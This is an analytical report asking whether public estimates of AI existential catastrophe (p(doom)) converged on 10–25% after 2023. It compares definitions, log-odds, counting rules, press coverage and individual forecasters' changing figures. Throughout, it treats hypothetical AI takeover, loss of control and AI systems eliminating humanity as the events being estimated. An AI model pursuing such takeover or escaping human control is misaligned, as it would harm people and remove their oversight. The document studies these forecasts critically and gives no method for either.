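# Did prominent estimates of AI catastrophe converge on 10–25% after 2023?

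## What the estimates measure and what convergence would require

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or some other permanent ruin of humanity's future. Heads of AI companies, researchers, philosophers and journalists have all given such numbers, nearly always as personal judgements rather than the output of a model. Since 2023, the figures that reporters quote most have been between 10% and 25%, inclusive. Whether this means informed opinion has converged depends on what each number refers to and what counts as convergence.

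The term p(doom) started as forum shorthand, and a sceptic seems to have written it first. In May 2009 the programmer Tim Tyler wondered in a comment on the discussion site LessWrong why p(doom) had been "so consistently overestimated". Tyler meant the end of the world in general, not AI in particular, and suspected that doom was good marketing. Some readers later credited the term to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and probably the best-known pessimist about AI, but he dislikes it. According to the LessWrong post *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, he would rather ask people what minimum policy they think would prevent extinction. A commenter on that post remembers people in the San Francisco Bay Area asking one another for their p(doom) before the spring of 2022.

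The term P(doom) reached a wider public in 2023. OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 that March, and within months Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field, were warning of catastrophe. Hinton resigned from Google that year, citing his age and the growing danger of the technology (Harford, 2026, *The problem with P(doom)*). General news outlets picked up the term in September 2026, after a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend), supported him and gave a numerical estimate. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, published by the news site Axios, reported an online panic among people who had not known that AI researchers calculate such odds. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, faced questions about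 the dangers in the House of Commons, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

### Outcomes, deadlines and conditions

"Doom" has no agreed meaning. Some people mean extinction, while others, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes, include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) take the term to refer typically to extinction within the 21st century, but their definition of existential risk also covers futures in which humans survive in a permanently and drastically worse condition. These meanings differ so much that two people can give the same estimate without agreeing. *Taboo P(doom)*, another LessWrong post, describes two hypothetical people with the same p(doom), one of whom expects machines to take humans apart for their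 atoms while the other expects a slow disempowerment in which nobody dies.

Whether a person's estimate falls between 10% and 25% can depend on which event is being estimated. Fortune's *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'* (2023) gave that range as Paul Christiano's estimate of an AI takeover that leaves many or most humans dead. Christiano had published a fuller breakdown that April. He put 11% on most humans dying because of an AI takeover, 22% on a takeover whether or not people die, and 46% on humanity irreversibly damaging its future in some way, all within roughly ten years of somebody building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. The first two figures are within the 10–25% range, but the third is far above it.

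Some compilations are careless about what an estimate measures. In October 2023 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave a 10% to 25% chance, with no deadline, that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". His figure combined the risk of a fault in the AI itself with the risk of people, organisations or states doing harm. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his wording in a footnote, but its main text lists the figure among estimates of human extinction from losing control of superintelligent AI. Wright (2026), in *'P(doom)' Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*, likewise defines p(doom) as the odds of a runaway system exterminating humankind and then gives Amodei's range as an example. A reader who sees that range next to Hinton's 10% to 20% for extinction will think the two men agree, although they were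 estimating different outcomes.

Deadlines matter as much. Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI systems forecast the chance of AI killing around a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Philip Tetlock, a forecasting researcher involved in the project, has long held that a usable forecast needs an objective outcome and a date. Most p(doom) statements have neither, and when there is a date, it can be misreported. Hubinger said "within the next decade" in September 2026. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes him correctly but a few lines later changes this to "by 2030", which cuts the period by more than half.

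Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10%. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated a chance of about 1 in 10 that unaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years, a figure that *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* examines at length. Ord did not assume that the risk is spread evenly over time, but if it were, his estimate would imply about a 1% chance in any single decade. Two people can therefore both say "10%" and differ roughly tenfold about the next ten years. Ord's estimate also includes catastrophes that people survive.

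Then there are conditions. Growiec and Prettner distinguish p(doom) from p(doom | TAI), the probability of doom once transformative AI exists, by which they mean AI able to do every economically valuable task better than people. If nearly all the danger comes through such AI, the two are linked by a simple product:

p(doom) ≈ p(TAI) × p(doom | TAI)

Ord started from roughly an even chance that AI able to outperform humans at almost every task will arrive this century, so his overall estimate of 10% implies a risk of about 20% if such AI arrives. Quoted side by side without their conditions, the two figures would look like estimates from two different people within the 10–25% range.

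Estimates also depend on what they assume people will do about the danger. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* asks everyone for at least two numbers, one assuming that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) is built soon with present techniques and one for all things considered, because how hard the problem is and how competently humanity will handle it are separate questions. A commenter there objects that nobody will build superintelligence with present techniques, so the conditional number could badly overstate the risk. The conditional number can certainly be much higher than the overall one. Christiano, for example, put the chance of takeover by AI systems that humans build at 15%, but at about 50% if nobody tried to prevent it.

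Surveys can ask every respondent about the same event, although wording still matters. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues asked each participating AI researcher in 2023 one of three questions about human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. In one, the cause was future AI advances. In another, it was human inability to control advanced AI. The third added a limit of 100 years to the first wording. Depending on the question, 41.2% to 51.4% of respondents gave a probability above 10%. Some of that difference may be chance, but it is a reason not to read small shifts in loosely worded public estimates as changes of mind.

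### Measuring distance and spread

Even when estimates concern the same event, percentage points are a poor measure of the differences between them near zero. The usual remedy is to compare log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, p/(1−p), where p is the probability. A probability of 10%, for example, is odds of 1 to 9.

| Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 to 9,999 | −9.2 |
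| 1% | 1 to 99 | −4.6 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.2 |
| 25% | 1 to 3 | −1.1 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | +4.6 |

An increase from 10% to 25% triples the odds, which is a change of about 1.1 units in natural log-odds. An increase from 0.01% to 1% multiplies the odds by 101, or about 4.6 units. The second disagreement is therefore larger in log-odds, even though it spans only about 1 percentage point and the first spans 15.

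Distance on the log-odds scale measures how much evidence it would take to move one person to another's view. Under Bayes' rule, a new piece of evidence multiplies a person's odds by how much more likely that evidence is if doom is coming than if it is not. On the log scale, that multiplication becomes addition. Ord made a related point, that a sceptic at 1 in 100 is not so far from his 1 in 10 in terms of information. The distance is 2.4 units, which corresponds to evidence 11 times more likely if doom is coming than if it is not.

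Log-odds also have faults. Percentages are the right scale for expected losses, since going from 10% to 25% adds far more danger than going from 0.01% to 1%. Few people can tell by introspection whether they believe 0.01% or 0.1%, yet those answers are 2.3 units apart in log-odds. An answer of 0% has no finite log-odds, so anyone computing a spread has to drop it or replace it with a small number. It makes sense to look at both scales and to be suspicious of a result that appears on only one.

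There is also more than one way to measure dispersion, the spread of a set of estimates. The standard deviation is roughly the typical distance from the average, and a few estimates of 99% can inflate it. The interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the estimates, so extreme answers barely affect it. Averages can also mislead. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the 1,321 AI researchers who answered the first of the 2023 survey questions gave a mean estimate of 16.2%, which is inside the 10–25% band, but a median of only 5%. The standard deviation of their answers was 23 percentage points, and the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%.

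Kauk put the same question to 241 language models in November 2026, and their answers are a good example of real narrowing. The middle 90% of estimates ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points. The standard deviation was 5.5 points among models released before 5 March 2026 and 3.4 among later ones, while the typical estimate showed no clear change. Kauk does not interpret this as independent agreement about the risk, since the models' training data probably included published expert polls. The spread narrowed because newer models gave more uniform answers than older ones, without any model's estimate changing. The spread among human commentators could narrow in the same way if new people joined the discussion.

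### Four claims in one

The statement that estimates converged on 10–25% combines several claims, some of which could be true while others are false. The weakest is that estimates clustered in the band, meaning that a large share of them fell there at one time. Testing this requires a comparison with other ranges of equal width. In log-odds, the ranges from about 3.6% to 10% and from 25% to 50% are as wide as the band, because the odds triple across each. If either contains as many estimates as the band does, the band is not distinctive. The count also needs a rule, fixed in advance, for answers that are hard to classify. "More than 10%" has no upper limit, and "10% to 90%" includes the whole band but extends far above it.

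Strictly, estimates converge when they move closer together over time, so the claim to test is that their spread narrowed after 2023. Testing it requires estimates of the same event's probability from comparable groups at two dates. A spread that stayed the same or grew would count against the claim. So would a spread that shrank in percentage points but not in log-odds, because the estimates might only have moved towards zero, where even large disagreements amount to small differences in percentage points.

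The spread of estimates can shrink even if nobody changes their estimate. Suppose five people give 1%, 5%, 15%, 50% and 90% in 2023, and by 2026 five newcomers have added 10%, 12%, 15%, 20% and 20%, while the original five have kept their figures. The share of estimates in the 10–25% band rises from one in five to six in ten, the standard deviation drops from 34 points to 25, and the interquartile range drops from 45 to 10. Showing that people moved into the band therefore requires at least two dated estimates of the same event from each person. The claim fails if those now in the band were already there when they first gave a number, or if as many people left as arrived.

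Small changes in an estimate prove little. Axios reported that Hinton has said anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". Christiano wrote that he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. The distance from 33% to 66% is about 1.4 units of log-odds, more than the full width of the 10–25% band, so a person's estimate could move in or out of the band without any new information.

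The remaining claim is that people who were near 0% or 99% in 2023 still hold much the same views. Evidence against it would be a pair of dated statements showing that someone moved from one extreme to the middle. Log-odds matter most for this test, because a sceptic who goes from 0.01% to 1% still sounds like a sceptic but has moved about four times the width of the 10–25% band in log-odds. It is harder to classify someone who gave 99% in 2023 and has given no figure since. They may or may not still hold that view, and treating the old figure as current would make the extremes look more stable than the evidence shows.

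## How many published estimates lie between 10% and 25%

Volunteers maintain a public table of named people's p(doom) estimates, which had 39 entries on 5 December 2026. Eight of those estimates, about a fifth, lie wholly between 10% and 25%, and thirteen are at 50% or higher.

The years below come from that table, except Shane Legg's, which the table lists as 2025 although he gave his answer in 2011. The table gives no year for the people listed here without one.

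| Where the estimate lies | People | Estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Wholly within 10–25% | 8 | Dario Amodei 10–25% (2025), Yoshua Bengio 20% (2023), Vitalik Buterin 12% (2025), Lex Fridman 10% (2025), Geoffrey Hinton 10–20% (2024), Lina Khan about 15%, Elon Musk about 10–20%, Toby Ord 10% (2023) |
| 50% or more | 13 | Paul Christiano 50% (2023), Andrew Critch 85% (2024), David Duvenaud 85% (2025), Dan Hendrycks over 80% (2023), Geoffrey Irving 50% (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo 70–80% (2025), David Krueger 75%, Connor Leahy 90% or more (2024), Emad Mostaque 50% (2024), Zvi Mowshowitz 70% (2025), Max Tegmark over 90% (2025), Roman Yampolskiy 99.9–99.999999%, Eliezer Yudkowsky over 95% |
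| Wholly below 10% | 6 | "15" (a pseudonym) under 1% (2026), Marc Andreessen 0% (2024), Grady Booch about 0% (2023), Destiny 5% (2026), Yann LeCun under 0.01% (2024), Casey Newton 5% |
| A range that overlaps or touches the band | 9 | Scott Aaronson 5–50% (2026), Holden Karnofsky 10–90% (2022), Shane Legg 5–50% (2011), Jan Leike 10–90% (2023), William MacAskill 1–10%, Benjamin Mann 0–10% (2025), Kevin Roose 5–15%, Emmett Shear 5–50%, Nate Silver 5–10% (2025) |
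| No upper limit | 1 | Evan Hubinger over 10% (2026) |
| No usable number | 2 | Sam Altman over 0% (2025), Demis Hassabis over 0% (2024) |

Nobody's estimate lies wholly between 25% and 50%, so raising the top of the band to 49% would add no one. But raising the bottom to 11% would leave only three of the eight people in the band (Bengio, Buterin and Khan), because the other five gave either exactly 10% or a range that starts there.

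### How the counting rule changes the result

Most of the difficulty in counting comes from estimates given as ranges. The strict rule counts an estimate only if all of it falls between 10% and 25%, so it excludes Roose's 5–15%, which partly overlaps that band, along with Yudkowsky's 95%. Other rules are just as defensible.

| Rule | Inside the band | Estimates counted |
|---|---|---|
| The whole estimate must lie within 11–25% | 3 | 39 |
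| The whole estimate must lie within 10–25% | 8 | 39 |
| Each range becomes its midpoint in percentage points | 9 | 36 |
| Each range becomes its midpoint in log-odds | 11 | 36 |
| Any overlap with the band is enough | 18 | 37 |

The two midpoint rules disagree about four people. Aaronson, Legg and Shear all gave 5–50%. The midpoint of that range is 27.5% in percentage points, which is above the 10–25% band, but about 19% in log-odds, which is inside it. Roose's midpoint is inside the band in percentage points, at 10%, but below it in log-odds, at just under 9%. None of the four stated a midpoint, so either rule assigns them an estimate they did not give. The overlap rule is looser still, since it counts Leike in the band even though his range of 10–90% covers most of the scale.

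Even the loosest rule puts slightly under half of the estimates in the 10% to 25% band. A more useful test is whether the band holds more estimates than other ranges of the same width. Under the strict rule, with both ends included, it holds eight. That is more than other ranges of the same width in log-odds, with five estimates from 3.6% to 10%, three from 25% to 50% (all exactly 50%) and five from 50% to 75%. But the range from 0% to 15%, which has the same width in percentage points, holds 14.

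The estimates cluster modestly between 10% and 25%, but on only one of the two scales. Even that result probably overstates the clustering, because the band has the same limits as Amodei's range, and a range drawn around already famous estimates will contain a fair number of them.

The median supports the 10–25% band better than the count does. Taking the midpoint of each range in percentage points, and the lower limit of figures such as "over 80%", gives a median of about 24% for the 36 usable estimates. Taking midpoints in log-odds instead gives about 19%. Both medians are inside the band, but the middle half of the estimates runs from about 9% to about 73% with percentage-point midpoints. Reporting a typical estimate of around 20% would be accurate, but few people on the list gave a figure near that.

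### What the entries have in common

A single count combines 39 entries that did not all answer the same question at the same time. Legg's 5–50% comes from a written interview in May 2011, more than a decade before ChatGPT. The table dates Ord's 10% to October 2023, though he published it in 2020. An August 2025 copy of the table on Sizzltek, a wiki, cites posts from the autumn of 2023 for the figures from Amodei and from Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, but the table now dates both to 2025. Amodei gave Axios a figure of 25% in September 2025, but the table lists his 2023 range under the 2025 date.

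Only five entries date from 2026: those of 15, Aaronson, Destiny, Hubinger and Irving. None lies wholly within 10–25%. Five people are too few to show a trend, but their estimates don't support the idea that recent ones have been converging on that range.

The entries also differ in what they estimate. Christiano's 50% is rounded from his 46% for humanity irreversibly damaging its future. If the table used his 22% for an AI takeover instead, he would move into the band and the strict count would be nine. Irving, a computer scientist who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Safety Institute, put the chance at 50% if somebody builds superintelligence. If he also thought there was an even chance of that, his overall estimate from this cause would be 25%, the top of the band. Hubinger's figure covers only the next ten years, and 15's covers extinction by 2100.

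The table lists Karnofsky's estimate as "10–90%", but this is hardly an estimate. In 2022 he wrote about a scenario in which transformative AI arrives very soon, and said he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover in that scenario below 10% or above 90%.

Some of the lowest figures may be conversions of remarks that contained no number. Booch, a software engineer, compared the risk to all the oxygen in his room moving to one corner, and the table lists him at "c. 0%". The table cites TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity and we should stop* for LeCun's figure of under 0.01%. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, keeps a rival list, *List of p(doom) values*, in which LeCun's entry has the comment that doom is less likely than an asteroid. It isn't clear whether LeCun ever gave a percentage himself. This doesn't affect the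 count, since he is far below 10% either way, but it would greatly affect a measure of spread in log-odds.

Some pages credit Lex Fridman's 10% to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google. Fridman, a computer scientist and podcast host, interviewed Pichai in June 2025. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*, Fridman described p(doom) as the probability that AI might destroy all of human civilisation, said his own was about 10%, and asked for Pichai's. Pichai gave no number. He called the underlying risk "actually pretty high" but was optimistic because he thought humanity would unite against the danger if it became serious. Xony's *Sundar Pichai on Future of Artificial Intelligence* nevertheless attributes an estimate of around 10% to Pichai. The table correctly lists Fridman. Listing Pichai instead would wrongly put a third company leader in the 10–25%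 band, alongside Amodei and Musk.

The 39 people are not a random sample. Each person had to state a number in public and a volunteer had to add it, which favours people who are famous or who like talking about p(doom). Four entries (Buterin, Critch, Destiny and Duvenaud) come from a single podcast, *Doom Debates*. The choice of people alone can change the result considerably. PauseAI lists 22 people, 18 of whom are also among the 39. Of the six people whose estimates are entirely below 10%, it includes only LeCun. If we count only the 18 people on both lists, using the figures from the larger table, the share between 10% and 25% rises from a fifth to a third (six people).

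### Company leaders, academics and safety researchers

A cluster could exist within one kind of expert and disappear when everyone is counted together. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* sorts people by whether they think outside control of AI can work, from those who consider it sufficient to those who think the problem unsolvable. This helps readers understand the arguments, but it can't be used to look for clusters, because people who think the problem is unsolvable will give high numbers. Sorting by occupation avoids this.

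| Group | People | Within 10–25% | 50% or more | Below 10% | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders of AI companies and labs | 9 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Academics who became worried | 6 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Safety researchers | 11 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| Everyone else | 13 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 |

The leaders are people who run, have run or co-founded an organisation that develops AI. Only Amodei's and Musk's estimates are inside the band. Mostaque, who co-founded the image-generation company Stability AI, puts the risk at 50%. LeCun, once Meta's chief AI scientist and now the founder of AMI Labs, puts it near zero. Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Shear, who was briefly interim chief executive of OpenAI, both gave 5–50%. Mann co-founded Anthropic with Amodei, but his range of 0–10% overlaps with Amodei's 10–25% only at 10%. Altman and Hassabis, who lead OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have not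 committed to a number. Altman has called the risk big enough to take seriously, and Hassabis has called it worth researching carefully.

Whether the academics' estimates cluster between 10% and 25% depends on who is included. Hinton and Bengio, who spent their careers building the technology before warning about it, both fall in that range, although Hinton has also given a much higher figure than his headline estimate. But they are only two people, and LeCun, often named with them as the third "godfather of AI", is far below the range. Including the other university scientists on the list who take the danger seriously widens the spread. Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, gave 5–50%, while Krueger and Duvenaud, both machine-learning professors, and Tegmark, a physicist, are all at 75% or above.

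None of the 11 safety researchers gave an estimate wholly within 10–25%. Eight gave 50% or more, and the answers from the other three (Hubinger, Karnofsky and Leike) are too imprecise to classify. Some people could go in a different group (Leahy co-founded EleutherAI, which built language models, and Krueger works on reducing AI risk), but moving either of them would not change the number of estimates within that range. People who already fear a catastrophe are more likely to become safety researchers, so the group's high estimates are not straightforward evidence of a high risk.

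Twelve of the remaining 13 people gave estimates of about 15% or less. They include Khan, a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, the philosophers Ord and MacAskill, the statistician Nate Silver, the journalists Newton and Roose, and the live streamer Destiny. The exception is Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, who gave 70%. If any groups cluster, they are the safety researchers, at 50% and above, and this mixed group of outsiders, at 15% and below. The estimates between 10% and 25% come from some of these outsiders and four very well-known men.

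### Whose figures the press repeats

Three of those four, Hinton, Musk and Amodei, supply most of the numbers in news coverage. The table below compares seven articles from 2025 and 2026. One is Axios' June column *Behind the Curtain* (2025). The other six followed the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon in September 2026, and include Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet when so many* (2026) and Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

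| Article | Hinton | Musk | Amodei | Hubinger | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axios, June 2025 | – | up to 20% | 10–25% | – | Fridman 10% |
| Lichtenberg | 10–20% | – | – | over 10% | – |
| Semafor | 10% | – | – | – | – |
| Axios, on the extinction debate | 10–20% | up to 20% | 25% | over 10% | – |
| Axios, on how AI could kill | 10–20% | about 20% | 10–25% | – | Yampolskiy 99.99% |
| Shendruk | – | 10–30% | 10–25% | over 10% | Hendrycks over 80%, Yudkowsky over 95% |
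| Harford | 10% | – | – | over 10% | – |

The seven articles contain 21 figures from named or identifiable people, excluding Altman's "over 0%", which Shendruk also lists. Hinton, Musk and Amodei account for 13 of them, and Hubinger for four. None of the 21 is below 10%, and only three are at 50% or above, compared with a third of the people in the volunteers' table. LeCun appears in one of the Axios articles, but with a comparison to nuclear war instead of a percentage.

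The seven articles are a small, unsystematic sample, mostly from a few weeks of one news story. Still, someone who read them all would see 21 numbers, nearly all in or near the 10–25% range, and might not notice that they came from eight people. Those people's estimates are also not all fully independent. Semafor presented Hinton's remark that 10% was "a not unreasonable estimate" as an echo of what Hubinger had said the day before, so Hinton's figure is closer to an endorsement of Hubinger's than a separate estimate.

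Reporters understandably choose these people, because a Nobel laureate who left Google or a chief executive who fears his own product makes a better story than a safety researcher who has been worried for twenty years. But articles go wrong when they generalise from them. The 2025 Axios column quoted figures from Musk, Amodei and Fridman, and concluded that "the very makers of AI" see a chance of 1 in 10, or maybe 1 in 5, that it wipes out the species. Fridman is best known as an interviewer, and Amodei's range was not for extinction, so only Musk's figure supports that conclusion. The column also quoted Pichai, who had declined to give a number.

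The September 2026 Axios explainer on how AI could kill everyone was more accurate in calling the estimates scattered, but three of the four percentages it gave (Musk's, Amodei's and Hinton's) were between 10% and 25%.

Lichtenberg suggests that an "availability cascade" would make this worse. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Timur Kuran use this term for a process in which a claim seems more plausible each time people repeat it, whatever the evidence for it. A cascade can amplify a correct warning as easily as a false one, but Lichtenberg points out that it can make agreement look much greater than it is.

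The same kind of repetition can make an estimate outside the 10–25% range look more widely shared than it is. Windows Central's *Google CEO claims the probability of AI causing existential doom is pretty* says that "multiple reports" suggest a 99.999999% probability that AI ends humanity, but only Yampolskiy gave that estimate.

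## Who moved into or out of the band after 2023

Eight people on the volunteers' table gave estimates wholly between 10% and 25%, but the table lists only current figures, so it can't show whether any of them moved there. A useful baseline is *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)*, which the blogger Scott Alexander published on 13 March 2023, shortly before GPT-4 came out. He wrote that numbers "vary all over the place" among people concerned about AI, and listed figures for six people along with his own.

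| Person | March 2023 | Latest | What the latest figure refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scott Aaronson | 2% | 5–50% (October 2026) | Any way humans doom themselves in which AI plays a causal role |
| William MacAskill | 3% | 1–10% (undated) | Not specified |
| Paul Christiano | 10–20% | 15% (September 2026) | Irreversible loss of control within three years |
| Eli Lifland | 35% | No comparable figure | – |
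| Holden Karnofsky | 50% | No comparable figure | – |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | over 90% | over 95% (undated) | Not specified |
| Scott Alexander | about 33% | 20% (2026) | The first AIs that humans cannot stop want to eliminate humanity |

The list is a rough baseline. Alexander wrote only that Yudkowsky "seems to think" the risk is over 90%, and warned that other pessimists were missing because he couldn't think of famous ones who had given a number. He also described Karnofsky's 50% as the answer to "a somewhat related question". The 50% may be just the midpoint of the 10% and 90% that Karnofsky had named in 2022 as the limits of reasonable opinion.

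Lifland, a forecaster, co-wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario with two endings, one in which AI kills nearly everyone and one in which it does not. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, he discussed why he and his co-authors wrote both endings although they thought the deadly one more likely. That ranking is not an overall probability of catastrophe, so there is no second figure to compare with his 35%.

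Alexander moved into the band. In 2023 he thought it "very plausible that we die" but more likely that people would survive, at least for a while. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), he put the chance at 20% that the first AIs to pass a "point of no return", after which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping them, will want to eliminate the human population. Both statements are about extinction. The fall from 33% in 2023 to 20% in 2026 is about 0.7 units of log-odds, a small change given that he said in 2023 that he went back and forth more than he could justify.

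Whether he moved into the band depends on how doom is defined, though. If those AIs don't eliminate humanity, Alexander sees a 30% chance that they permanently curtail human potential in some other way, for example by serving a regime with abhorrent values. Adding 30% of the remaining 80% to the original 20% gives 44%, far above the band. He gave no matching figure in 2023, so it isn't clear whether he has become more or less pessimistic about existential catastrophe overall.

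Alexander also kept his 20% after finding a reason to lower it. He now puts the chance of an international pause in AI development at 40%, which would cut his estimate to 12% if a pause eliminated the risk. He argued that a pause might only delay the danger, and that pauses are more likely in worlds that were already safer. He rounded a figure a few points below 20% back up to 20%, and conceded that he might be too attached to the number.

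Aaronson is harder to place because his range of 5–50% depends, he said, on the definition of doom. If the low end is for something like extinction, he has gone from 2% to 5%, a rise of about 0.9 log-odds units that leaves him below the band. The midpoint of his range is inside the band in log-odds but above it in percentage points. He does seem to have become more worried. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a blog post about Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book of the same name, he wrote that they had been more farsighted than he was and that he should at least revise his views.

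### The spread in 2023 and now

Five of the seven people have estimates at both dates. The table below uses the midpoint of each range on the relevant scale, and the lower limit of open-ended estimates such as "over 90%".

| Group and measure | March 2023 | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Five people, standard deviation | 33 points | 32 points |
| Five people, interquartile range | 30 points | 12.5 points |
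| Five people, standard deviation in log-odds | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Five people, interquartile range in log-odds | 2.8 | 0.3 |
| MacAskill, Alexander and Yudkowsky, standard deviation | 36 points | 39 points |
| The same three, standard deviation in log-odds | 2.3 | 2.6 |

The interquartile range appears to show strong convergence, but with only five people it is just the gap between the second-lowest and second-highest estimates. It shrank because Alexander's figure fell and Aaronson's midpoint rose from the bottom of the list to above Christiano's. If Aaronson's figure were 50%, the top of his range, the interquartile range would be 35 points, wider than in 2023, though in log-odds it would still be narrower, at 1.7.

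Aaronson and Christiano also answered different questions at the two dates. Aaronson's recent range covers more kinds of disaster, and Christiano's recent figure has a three-year deadline. Nothing suggests that the question changed much for the other three, and the standard deviation of their estimates rose slightly. That rise comes mostly from Yudkowsky's figure changing from "over 90%" to "over 95%". If his figure is held at 90%, the spread is almost the same as in 2023 (37 points, or 2.3 units of log-odds). These three estimates show no sign of convergence, though the sample is tiny.

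### Christiano's changing questions

Judged only by his headline numbers, Christiano appears to have left the band in 2023 and returned in 2026. Alexander listed him at 10–20% in March 2023. By May the press was quoting him at 50%, and the volunteers' table still shows that figure.

The breakdown he published in between, on 27 April 2023, suggests an explanation. A forum post, *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model*, reproduces its parts:

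- The 22% for an AI takeover consists of 15% for takeover by AI systems that humans build and 7% for takeover by smarter systems that those systems build later.
- The chance that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI is 20%, with 11% from a takeover and 9% from other causes, such as more destructive wars.
- The 46% for an irreversibly damaged future includes the 22% for takeover and the 9% for mass death without one, which leaves 15% for everything else.

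The 50% quoted in the press is close to his 46% for an irreversibly damaged future, and Alexander's 10–20% is close to his figures for takeover and mass death. There is therefore no reason to think he changed his mind in those weeks. He also asked readers to treat his numbers as having half a significant figure.

Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026 and has given at least five more numbers since.

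| Date in 2026 | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 September | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | 1 year | 4% |
| 9 September | The same | 3 years | 15% |
| 10 November | AI takeover if developers build AI as fast as possible | None stated | About 50% |
| 10 November | AI misalignment ends normal life through death, enslavement or collateral damage | 1 year | Maybe 20% |
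| 16 November | AI takeover | 1 year | "More like" 10% than 1% |

Christiano (2026) gave the September figures in a footnote to *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, describing them as subjective beliefs and not the output of a model. He had already put the risk of takeover at 22% in 2023, so the clear change is in the timing, although Semafor treated the statement as a shift by a longstanding believer that AI would develop fairly gradually and safely. In 2023 he tied nearly all of the risk to the decade after somebody builds powerful AI, whenever that might be, but he now puts the risk at 15% within three calendar years. A later loss of control would add to that, so his overall estimate is at least 15% and could be anywhere from the middle of the band upwards.

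Neither of the November figures corresponds to the 4% from September, though they look like a rapid increase. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, reported the coin flip and the 20% from a lecture in Toronto. The coin flip applies only to the fastest possible development, and the 20% includes people whose lives AI disrupts without a takeover.

The podcast remark of 16 November is closer to the September question. Constantin (2026) turned it into a point estimate in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, but Christiano had said only that the risk was more like 10% than 1%. The midpoint between 1% and 10% in log-odds is about 3.2%, so his earlier 4% also fits that description. He may have become more worried between September and November, but these numbers don't show it.

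His reasons suggest that he did become more worried during 2026 as a whole. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes him calling the field's course over the last three to six months "extremely alarming".

### The people most often quoted

Amodei's estimate seems to have risen to the top of the band, from 10–25% in October 2023 to 25% in September 2025. According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), when asked for his p(doom), he said he hated the term but saw a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". The split is probably rough, since the two figures add up to 100% and leave out any middling outcome. I wouldn't count this as a change of mind, because the new figure lies within his old range and both estimates concern a broad disaster rather than extinction specifically.

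Bengio's only usable figure is from July 2023, when he said he "got around, like, 20 per cent probability" of a catastrophic outcome. His inputs included a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade and a greater than 50% chance that AI or people would then turn the technology against humanity at scale. Multiplying those two gives more than 25%, so something else must have lowered his estimate into the band. The volunteers' table still shows this figure more than three years later, but we can't infer his current view from it.

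Musk's history is no better documented. Axios wrote in 2025 that he had put his p(doom) "as high as 20%", and its September 2026 explainer gave "around 20%". The volunteers' table lists about 10–20%, without a year. These could all be versions of the same remark. In July 2025, after his company released its model Grok 4, Musk said that AI would most likely turn out well and that he had somewhat reconciled himself to the possibility that it wouldn't, but he gave no number. All of these figures are compatible with the band, but they don't show when he entered it.

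Hinton has given figures more often, and they are easy to misread. In a Q&A in June 2024, he gave 10–20% after taking other people's opinions into account, but over 50% as his independent impression, meaning what he would believe from the arguments alone. PauseAI notes that he once said "Kinda 50-50" about good outcomes for humanity, having earlier mentioned 10%. Those two remarks don't show that he moved out of the band, because a 50% chance of a good outcome doesn't imply a 50% chance of extinction. Humanity could survive in a bad state.

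Hinton again said 10–20% on CNN on 12 August 2026, according to Axios. Four weeks later he told the BBC that 10% was not unreasonable, but he was echoing Hubinger, so the remark isn't evidence that he had lowered his own figure. According to Harford, Hinton added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

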